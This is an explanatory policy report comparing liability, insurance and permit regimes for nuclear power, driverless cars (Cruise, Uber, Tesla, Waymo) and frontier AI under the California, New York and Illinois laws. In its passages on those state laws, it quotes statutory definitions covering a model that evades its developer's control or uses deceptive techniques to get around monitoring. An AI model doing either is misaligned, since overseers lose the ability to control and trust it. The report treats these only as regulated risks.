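Insurance would be of limited use if victims had to spend years proving that the operator was careless, so the Act provides for a waiver of defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a release of radiation that the Commission has judged to be serious enough. The operator then cannot argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was at fault. It also cannot argue that a claim is too late if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. The result is close to strict liability, but victims must still prove that the radiation caused their injury, which can be very hard with an illness such as cancer.

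In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages where the federal government would have to pay them on the defendant's behalf, which mainly protects contractors of the Department of Energy. Commercial operators can still have to pay them. The owners of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania argued that punishing a company had no place in a scheme designed to compensate victims. McKee (1995), writing for a federal appeals court in *In Re TMI*, rejected the argument and allowed residents to seek punitive damages under state law.

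After that decision, every reactor owner in the country could have to help pay a punitive award if it were large enough to reach the second layer. The company at fault would pay no more per reactor than the others, so the award would have almost no deterrent effect. A House committee had earlier considered banning the use of the pool's money for punitive awards, but dropped the idea because operators might then have faced unlimited liability. McKee also worried that large awards to the first claimants could use up money that later victims needed, and suggested that the trial judge could put compensation first.

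### What Three Mile Island cost

The largest test of the Act came on 28 March 1979, when one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million of cover. Their adjusters were already paying families' living expenses by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. The insurers asked families to return any unspent money, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

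The litigation ended in 2003. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the insurers paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs. No American accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, so the industry-wide pool remains untested.

The government also punished the operators, who pleaded no contest in 1984 to criminal charges of running the plant in violation of the Commission's regulations. More than 2,000 residents sued over illnesses that they blamed on the radiation, and alleged that the operators had falsified the results of leak tests. The insurance paid quickly for families who needed a hotel room, but $71 million is small compared with the cost of the accidents that Congress had in mind.

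### Does the cap weaken care?

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage at a plant whose owner has one reactor and $5 billion in assets. With unlimited liability and no insurance, the owner would lose everything and the victims would receive $5 billion. Under Price-Anderson, the victims receive the full $10 billion. The insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor over a little more than four years. The owner of the damaged reactor owes the same $100 million as everybody else. The victims therefore receive twice as much as they would under unlimited liability without insurance, while the careless owner pays a fiftieth as much.

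Most of the deterrent disappears because the owners share the cost. The cap does not affect this result, since $10 billion is well below it.

If an accident causes more than roughly $16 billion of harm, the cap means that operators pay nothing for the excess. Critics call this a subsidy. Its yearly value is the chance of such an accident that year multiplied by the harm above the cap, and experts have disagreed widely about the chance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses a 1981 study that used insurance premiums to estimate how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core. The study's estimate was about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years.

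If one in a hundred of those accidents did $100 billion of harm above the cap, the subsidy would be worth $50,000 per reactor each year at the government's accident rate and $2.5 million at the insurers' rate, which is more than an average site pays for all its private liability cover. The one-in-a-hundred share is hypothetical and both accident rates describe the plants of several decades ago, so the calculation mostly shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed probabilities.

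Even a large subsidy might not make operators much less careful. The owner with $5 billion in assets would be judgment-proof in a $100 billion accident with or without the cap. The cap matters more to a company that could pay more than the capped amount. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), opponents of the Act argued that limiting liability would encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court upheld the limit, reasoning that licensing remained as strict as before and that an accident would be a financial disaster for the utility. On that view, the licence and the value of the plant provide most of the incentive to be careful, while the liability rules mainly provide compensation. This fits Shavell's economic analysis, in which weaker liability calls for stricter regulation.

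### Operators policing one another

Defenders of the pool also argue that sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to watch the others. In the $10 billion example, a company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant, so it would have a strong reason to find out who was running a plant badly.

The history supports this only in part. Trout points out that the pool dates from 1975, yet the operators did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. Perhaps $5 million per reactor was too little to worry about. The accident set off a public and regulatory backlash that hurt every nuclear company, and the operators realised that they were "hostages of each other". They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants.

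They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer (one owned by its customers) that covers damage to the plants themselves. The Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site to pay for cleaning up after an accident, and the mutual is currently the only company that sells it. An operator has to belong to the Institute to buy a policy, and the Institute's inspection results affect the premium. The industry's strongest private policing is therefore tied to property insurance, which operators pay for in advance, rather than to the liability pool.

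American Nuclear Insurers also does some monitoring of safety. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the Commission and the Institute. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that insurers' estimate of one core-damage accident in 400 years had been more accurate than the government's. This record is impressive, but high premiums could also reflect ordinary caution and a lack of competitors. Insurance also did not prevent the meltdown at Three Mile Island, which happened when American Nuclear Insurers was already insuring operators.

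Private policing has also relied on the public regulator. The Institute once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the Commission. Peer pressure can also keep information from the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence embarrassing to both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

### Could the same system work for AI?

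Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, has done the most to apply the nuclear model to frontier developers, including in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout favours strict, limited and exclusive developer liability for a narrow set of catastrophes. "Exclusive" means that victims could claim only from the developer, which would make it clear who has to buy the insurance.

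According to the 2025 article, insurance makes an industry safer only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Moral hazard is usually the first effect of insurance, because a company has less reason to be careful when somebody else pays for its accidents. Insurers can reverse it by inspecting their clients, charging the risky ones more, refusing cover to those without basic safeguards and paying for safety research.

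The industry must first have a problem that insurers could correct. Trout finds several in frontier AI: developers are racing for market share, competitors can copy one another's safety research, and a disaster at one company could ruin the reputation of all. Overconfident founders may also give too little attention to rare catastrophes. Trout had expected the main problem to be developers being unable to pay for the harm they cause, but concluded that it wasn't. The largest technology companies could survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, although some smaller developers could not.

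Insurers also need the right circumstances to do any good, and here frontier AI compares badly with nuclear power.

| What helps insurers improve safety | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few large clients that are worth inspecting | Yes | Yes |
| Clear liability, preferably without proof of fault | Largely | No |
| A specialised insurer, ideally owned by its clients | Yes | Only for smaller losses |
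| Policies that cover catastrophes | Yes, up to a limit | No |
| A danger that changes slowly | Mostly | No |
| Harm that rarely depends on criminals | Mostly | No |

Clear liability matters because an insurer can save money either by helping its client prevent accidents or by helping it win lawsuits, for instance by keeping damaging findings hidden. Negligence law makes insurers more tempted to focus on winning lawsuits. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, since courts judge each company partly by what its competitors do.

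The speed of change matters because insurers learn mostly from past losses. Trout finds that they have priced some very rare events fairly well when they knew to look for them, including pandemic deaths in life insurance. They did badly with dangers they had not thought of, such as an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. AI could easily produce more such dangers.

Trout proposes requiring each of the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Otherwise the richest companies would insure themselves, and nobody new would check their work.

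No insurer sells such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with about 0.3% for the average nuclear site. Insurers probably wouldn't sell cover much above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

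Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout concedes that it would be difficult. But insurers could base premiums on crude measures such as the size of a developer's operations. Such pricing would do little to make any particular release safer, though it might discourage developers from releasing models too quickly or too widely. Insurers could also require specific safeguards, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication.

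The analogy has weaknesses that better pricing would not fix. Nuclear insurance is a condition of the operating licence, so an uninsured operator has to shut down. American AI developers need no licence, so lawmakers would need another way to stop an uninsured company from training or releasing a model. There would also be far fewer companies to contribute to the pool. Raising $15 billion from ten developers would take $1.5 billion from each, compared with $158 million per reactor, although each developer would then have a much stronger reason to watch the other nine. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Unlike a meltdown, which happens at one plant on a known date, a faulty model might injure people in many countries over several months.

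### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. Brokers generally expected them to cover the kinds of losses that AI had caused so far, such as those from a chatbot's false statements, partly because courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. But the policies were unlikely to cover many catastrophes because, as Trout notes, standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

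Insurers have begun to exclude AI by name. In April, the Australian trade report *Silent alarm* (Insurance News, 2026) described insurers as "moving to shut down AI exposures". In August, Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers in the United States were preparing to do the same. By November, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026), exclusions were spreading through two common kinds of policy, general liability (which covers injuries and property damage) and errors and omissions (which covers mistakes in professional work). Most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

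The change is uneven. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported in October that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Businesses now use AI for tasks ranging from marketing to hiring, so an insurer could try to apply a loosely worded exclusion to an ordinary claim. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over coverage.

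A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, including the start-ups Armilla and Testudo and the large insurer Munich Re. When Trout surveyed these products in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents.

When insurers exclude AI claims, a rich developer has to pay its own damages, which may be good for safety. But if a small company builds a product on somebody else's model, an injured customer could win in court and collect very little. Ordinary American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but they do so because Price-Anderson insurance covers those claims. No equivalent scheme covers the AI claims that insurers are now excluding.

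## Driverless cars: permits, fines and jury verdicts

Among AI products, driverless cars have the longest record of completed cases in all three channels. A company may need a permit to run them, as nuclear operators do but American frontier developers do not. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company can test or deploy cars without a human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it can carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Anyone hurt in a crash can also sue.

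### Cruise: the price of one collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unidentified driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), it travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour with her still under it.

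Most of the legal trouble that followed was about the 20 feet of dragging and what Cruise told officials about it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash. Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging, then tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the relevant part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but a second report a week later still didn't mention the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report to NHTSA on 3 November.

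The DMV says the footage Cruise showed its officials ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account at the time.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deploying and testing cars without a driver, effective immediately. Cruise could request a hearing within 60 days, but a request would not pause the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. In the order, the DMV reasoned that Cruise's silence itself endangered the public, because officials could not judge whether the cars were safe without knowing what the cars had done.

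Cruise then stopped its driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported. It also fired nine executives, and was fined only much later.

The California Public Utilities Commission could fine Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Cruise offered $75,000. The Commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or some other amount under two other sections of the state code, and Cruise eventually agreed to the $112,500. SFist (2024), a San Francisco news site, reported that the Commission also declined to carry out an independent investigation that the city's transport agency had requested. The Commission relied on a report by an outside law firm that Cruise had paid.

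In September 2024 Cruise agreed to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement that the agency could enforce in court. Cruise had to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. For two years it also had to meet NHTSA officials every quarter and report regularly on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. The order gave no rights to third parties, so the injured woman could not have sued Cruise for breaking it.

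Federal prosecutors resolved the criminal case that November. They charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, but signed a deferred prosecution agreement that let them pursue the charge only if Cruise broke its promises within three years. Cruise admitted the offence, paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to set up a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors said they were lenient partly because Cruise had cooperated and the employees responsible had left.

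| Consequence | Date | Reason | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of both driverless permits | October 2023 | Unsafe driving and misleading the DMV | No fine |
| Settlement with the injured woman | Reported by June 2024 | Her injuries | $8 million, according to SFist |
| State utility regulator's penalty | June 2024 | Withholding information | $112,500 |
| Federal civil penalty | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
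| Federal criminal fine | November 2024 | A false report | $500,000 |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the reported settlement. All three punished Cruise for what it told officials rather than for dragging the woman down the street. Compensation for the injury came only through damages law, and Cruise settled that claim without a trial.

The suspension almost certainly cost far more than the fines and the settlement together. Cruise never regained its permits to operate without a human driver, and in December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, about a thousand times the total in the table. The closure had other causes too. Cruise was losing well over a billion dollars a year before the crash, and General Motors blamed the expense of expanding the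 service and growing competition. But Cruise had little chance of earning back the investment while it could not run robotaxis in its main market.

A suspension can also deter a judgment-proof company, which still has something to lose if its permit is valuable.

Suspension was a crude sanction, however, and the DMV seems to have been slow to use it for that reason. In August 2023, two months before the crash, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV's only formal power then was to suspend or revoke the permit. The DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. It had only ever taken formal action against two companies, Cruise and the Chinese company Pony.ai, according to the Assembly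 paper.

### Uber: why prosecutors charged the driver

Prosecutors charged Cruise over a document rather than an injury. Prosecutors in Arizona had already considered whether a developer of driverless cars could be guilty of a crime because its car had killed someone.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. Police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show. The defence later said that Vasquez had been listening to the show, not watching it.

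The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its test drivers and its "inadequate safety culture", as well as Arizona's weak oversight. The Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was in control, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

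In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney reviewing the case, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk did not explain the decision in detail, but Arizona law may explain it. Negligent homicide requires a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take, and a driver who appears to have been watching television easily meets that standard. To convict a company of such a felony, prosecutors generally have to show that it failed to perform a specific legal duty, or that its directors or senior managers took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it. Arizona had imposed few specific duties on companies testing driverless cars, and the poor decisions at Uber were spread among many people, which would have made it harder to show that somebody senior had been criminally reckless.

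Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum less than two weeks after the crash.

Uber received no criminal penalty after a death, but Cruise received one after an injury because it had broken a clear duty to file a complete report. Criminal law was easiest to apply where a regulation had already specified exactly what the company had to do.

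Uber faced a quicker sanction when Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona programme two months later and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

### Tesla: $200 million in punitive damages

The Benavides case against Tesla shows how powerful damages can be, though it concerned driver assistance rather than a driverless car. Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control speed, but Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road.

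On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

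The plaintiffs argued that a safer design would have prevented the crash. According to Fortune (2025), their lawyers said Tesla should have used geofencing, a software limit based on location, to keep Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. They also argued that Autopilot had detected the SUV but failed to warn McGee. Tesla had said it could not find the crash data, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered it from the car.

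In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. Angulo's losses came to about $70 million. In Florida a defendant normally pays only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla owed

33% × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.6 million

McGee had settled separately. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had settled many similar cases or had them dismissed.

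Tesla could have settled this case too, but it refused the plaintiffs' offer to accept $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. With compensatory damages alone, Tesla would have paid less than that at trial. The punitive award made a reasonable gamble very expensive, and other developers will probably consider that when they receive settlement offers.

#### The motions and the appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that it should pay no punitive damages because it had not shown "reckless disregard for human life" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026.

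Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free markets. The attorneys general of all three states asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Their support is notable because state attorneys general would often be the ones enforcing AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

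According to Electrek (2026), Tesla also says that the two sides agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share, it would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it is based on the victims' full loss of $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. Whether a cap is based on the defendant's share or the full loss could matter a great deal in AI cases, because a developer will often share the blame with a user.

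On Polinsky and Shavell's theory, the right amount of punitive damages to deter carelessness depends on how often Tesla escapes paying for harm of this kind. The $200 million brings Tesla's total to about 5.7 times its share of the loss, which would be right if Tesla normally paid in roughly one such case in six. Nobody outside the company can check how often it pays, because so many cases ended in settlements.

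#### What federal officials had required

Federal regulators had already acted on Autopilot but had asked for much less. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The Board can only make recommendations, and Tesla did not adopt this one. NHTSA, which has enforcement powers, opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles.

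That investigation led to a recall of more than two million Teslas in December 2023, because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on drivers using Autopilot away from motorways. The recall did not require Tesla to confine Autopilot to suitable roads or pay anybody who had been hurt. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update had worked, partly because cars with the update were still crashing.

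The recall came more than four years after Benavides Leon's death, but it reached every affected car in the country. The verdict directly benefited only the two sets of plaintiffs, though it may change what Tesla and other companies do in future. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) argues that Tesla should take the verdict as a warning that juries may no longer accept a strategy of blaming the driver.

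Tesla's supporters object that juries should not design cars. The Chamber's coalition told the appeals court that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The objection has some force, because a jury sees one terrible crash and not the journeys on which the same feature may have helped, and another jury could demand something different. But General Motors was already using geofencing, and had limited its own hands-free system to mapped motorways since 2017. American courts have also long treated safety regulations as a minimum. If the Eleventh Circuit agreed with the Chamber, a developer might avoid liability by arguing that nobody had yet required the missing safeguard. That would leave victims with little protection in a new industry, where few safeguards are standard.

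### Waymo: a ban within a week

California's DMV had better tools by the time the state next had to deal with a serious problem. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, it can cut the size of a company's fleet or restrict where, when and in what weather the cars drive. It can also require a company to put a human back in the car.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the cars posed "an imminent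 hazard to public safety".

The DMV imposed the ban six days after the first incident and did not need to go to court. It had taken 22 days to suspend Cruise, and Benavides Leon's family waited more than six years for a verdict that is still under appeal. The ban was also much narrower than the Cruise suspension. Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so the DMV did not have to choose between shutting down the business and negotiating a voluntary concession.

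Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. Tort law could have done very little here, because a construction worker whom a car narrowly misses usually has no loss to sue over. Waymo could have been fined if it had broken a rule, but a fine would not have kept its cars away from the next construction site. A permit restriction can do that after a near miss, before anyone is hurt.

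Waymo now has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a lawsuit, where the victim has to show what was wrong with the product. The DMV also doesn't have to find the fault in the software.

The effect spread beyond California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo paused freeway trips in the two Californian areas, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, and also in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Cruise had similarly stopped nationwide after losing its permits in one state. A state that is important enough to a company can therefore influence how it behaves in the rest of the country.

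Waymo had already tried to solve the problem. Its cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and the company had paused freeway trips in several cities and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Someone had wrongly judged the earlier fixes good enough to put the cars back on the freeway. The second review will be more useful if the DMV asks for better evidence than it had in the summer.

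An agency that acts before a hearing will sometimes be wrong, and the company loses money while it contests the decision. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways than human drivers, a long freeway ban could cause more crashes than it prevents. Restricting only the dangerous activity reduces both the company's losses and any extra crashes.

### What would work for general-purpose AI?

The duty to tell regulators the truth probably transfers best to AI developers. NHTSA required Cruise to report serious crashes within a day and to describe what happened before, during and after each one. A law could require a similar account of an incident involving a frontier model, and prosecutors could charge a developer that gave a false account.

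A lie by a frontier AI developer would be harder to catch than Cruise's. Cruise's omission came to light within days because the crash happened on a public street, emergency crews attended, the car recorded a video and several agencies were asking questions. If a model misbehaves inside a developer's computer systems, the developer may hold the only records. A lower chance of detection calls for a larger fine, as Becker's formula implies, or for better detection through measures such as audits and whistleblower protection. The $1.5 million that Cruise paid is in the same range as New York's maximum penalties for large frontier developers, and fines of this size accounted for little of the law's effect on Cruise.

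Targeted restrictions could also work for AI models, at least when a developer runs the model on its own computers. For instance, an official could order the developer to stop a model from acting on the internet but let it keep answering questions. The official would need the legal power to give such an order. The DMV has its power because California requires a permit for driverless cars. A restriction would be almost useless for a model that people had downloaded. Restricting a model might also disrupt more people than restricting a taxi fleet. A Waymo passenger can take another taxi, but thousands of businesses may have built products on a single model, so a regulator might hesitate to restrict it, much as the DMV hesitated over Cruise in August 2023.

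Staged permits rely on limited early use to show how dangerous a technology is. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the state's current staged permits for driverless vehicles. The maker of an ordinary-sized car must complete 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

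Even for cars, the test mileage is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, about 1,600 times the distance in each stage. The tests can reveal common faults but provide almost no information about the risk of a fatal crash, so regulators also need data from the many more miles that companies drive afterwards. According to the California State Assembly's paper, companies had told NHTSA of 927 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in the previous 12 months. The paper counts 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, only seven of them serious, and two deaths. Waymo alone had driven 61.5 million miles in California by late 2025. Officials can use figures like these to calculate a crash rate and see whether it is falling.

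General-purpose AI has no unit of use comparable to the mile driven. A regulator could count conversations or tasks, but a conversation about a recipe does not carry the same risk as one about a virus. Many harms would go uncounted because the victims would not know that a model had been involved. The catastrophes that worry people most may also never happen during a small trial, however many tasks the model completes without harm.

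Damages law transfers best to injuries that victims can trace to a particular developer, as Benavides Leon's family could. Even then, the Tesla jury's division of fault may be hard to apply to deliberate misuse, because McGee was careless but did not mean to hurt anybody. If a jury blamed a criminal for 95% of an attack and the developer for 5%, and the developer paid only its own share, victims would recover very little and the developer would have little reason to guard against criminals. Florida has partly closed this gap. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a customer in the car park of a shop that had provided too little security, and the state's supreme court did not let the shop reduce its share of the damages by blaming the gunman. Florida courts might apply the same rule to a developer whose poor safeguards let a criminal misuse its model, but other states divide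 fault differently.

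## American state laws on frontier AI: duties backed by capped fines

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, and can fine those that don't. None of the three issues permits for these models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later.

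The three statutes share most of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard because developers offer their models nationwide. That standard will last only if Congress does not override the state laws, as some federal bills would.

### Which developers and which dangers

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report incidents and publish a few basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses.

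The statutes are aimed at "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
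- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item leaves a gap. If a criminal directs a cyberattack personally and uses a model only for help, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The attack by the criminal who used Pellam's model to write a worm is probably one such attack.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, whether outsiders assess the risks, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The statutes don't set the danger thresholds or require any particular test. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection,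 calls this "a very light-touch approach" under which developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. It can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It reports confidentially to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of models it uses internally.

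New York's version is slightly more demanding. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement naming their owners and contacts. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the agency does not have to judge whether the model is safe.

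### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident. All three states define this as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
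- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without injury or property damage. If spies stole a model that could help design a weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was injured. Pellam would not have to report $40 million of spoiled food either. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents, but legislators narrowed several categories to those that cause actual harm. The California DMV could restrict Waymo after a near miss because it knew about it, but these definitions would keep state officials from learning about many near misses involving AI. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face soon raised the practical question of which incidents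 developers must report.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report incidents in California, through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but California will publish anonymised totals. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first deadline as 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

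### Who checks whether developers comply?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The attorney general has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and suspicion, so the probability of detection, in Becker's terms, is low.

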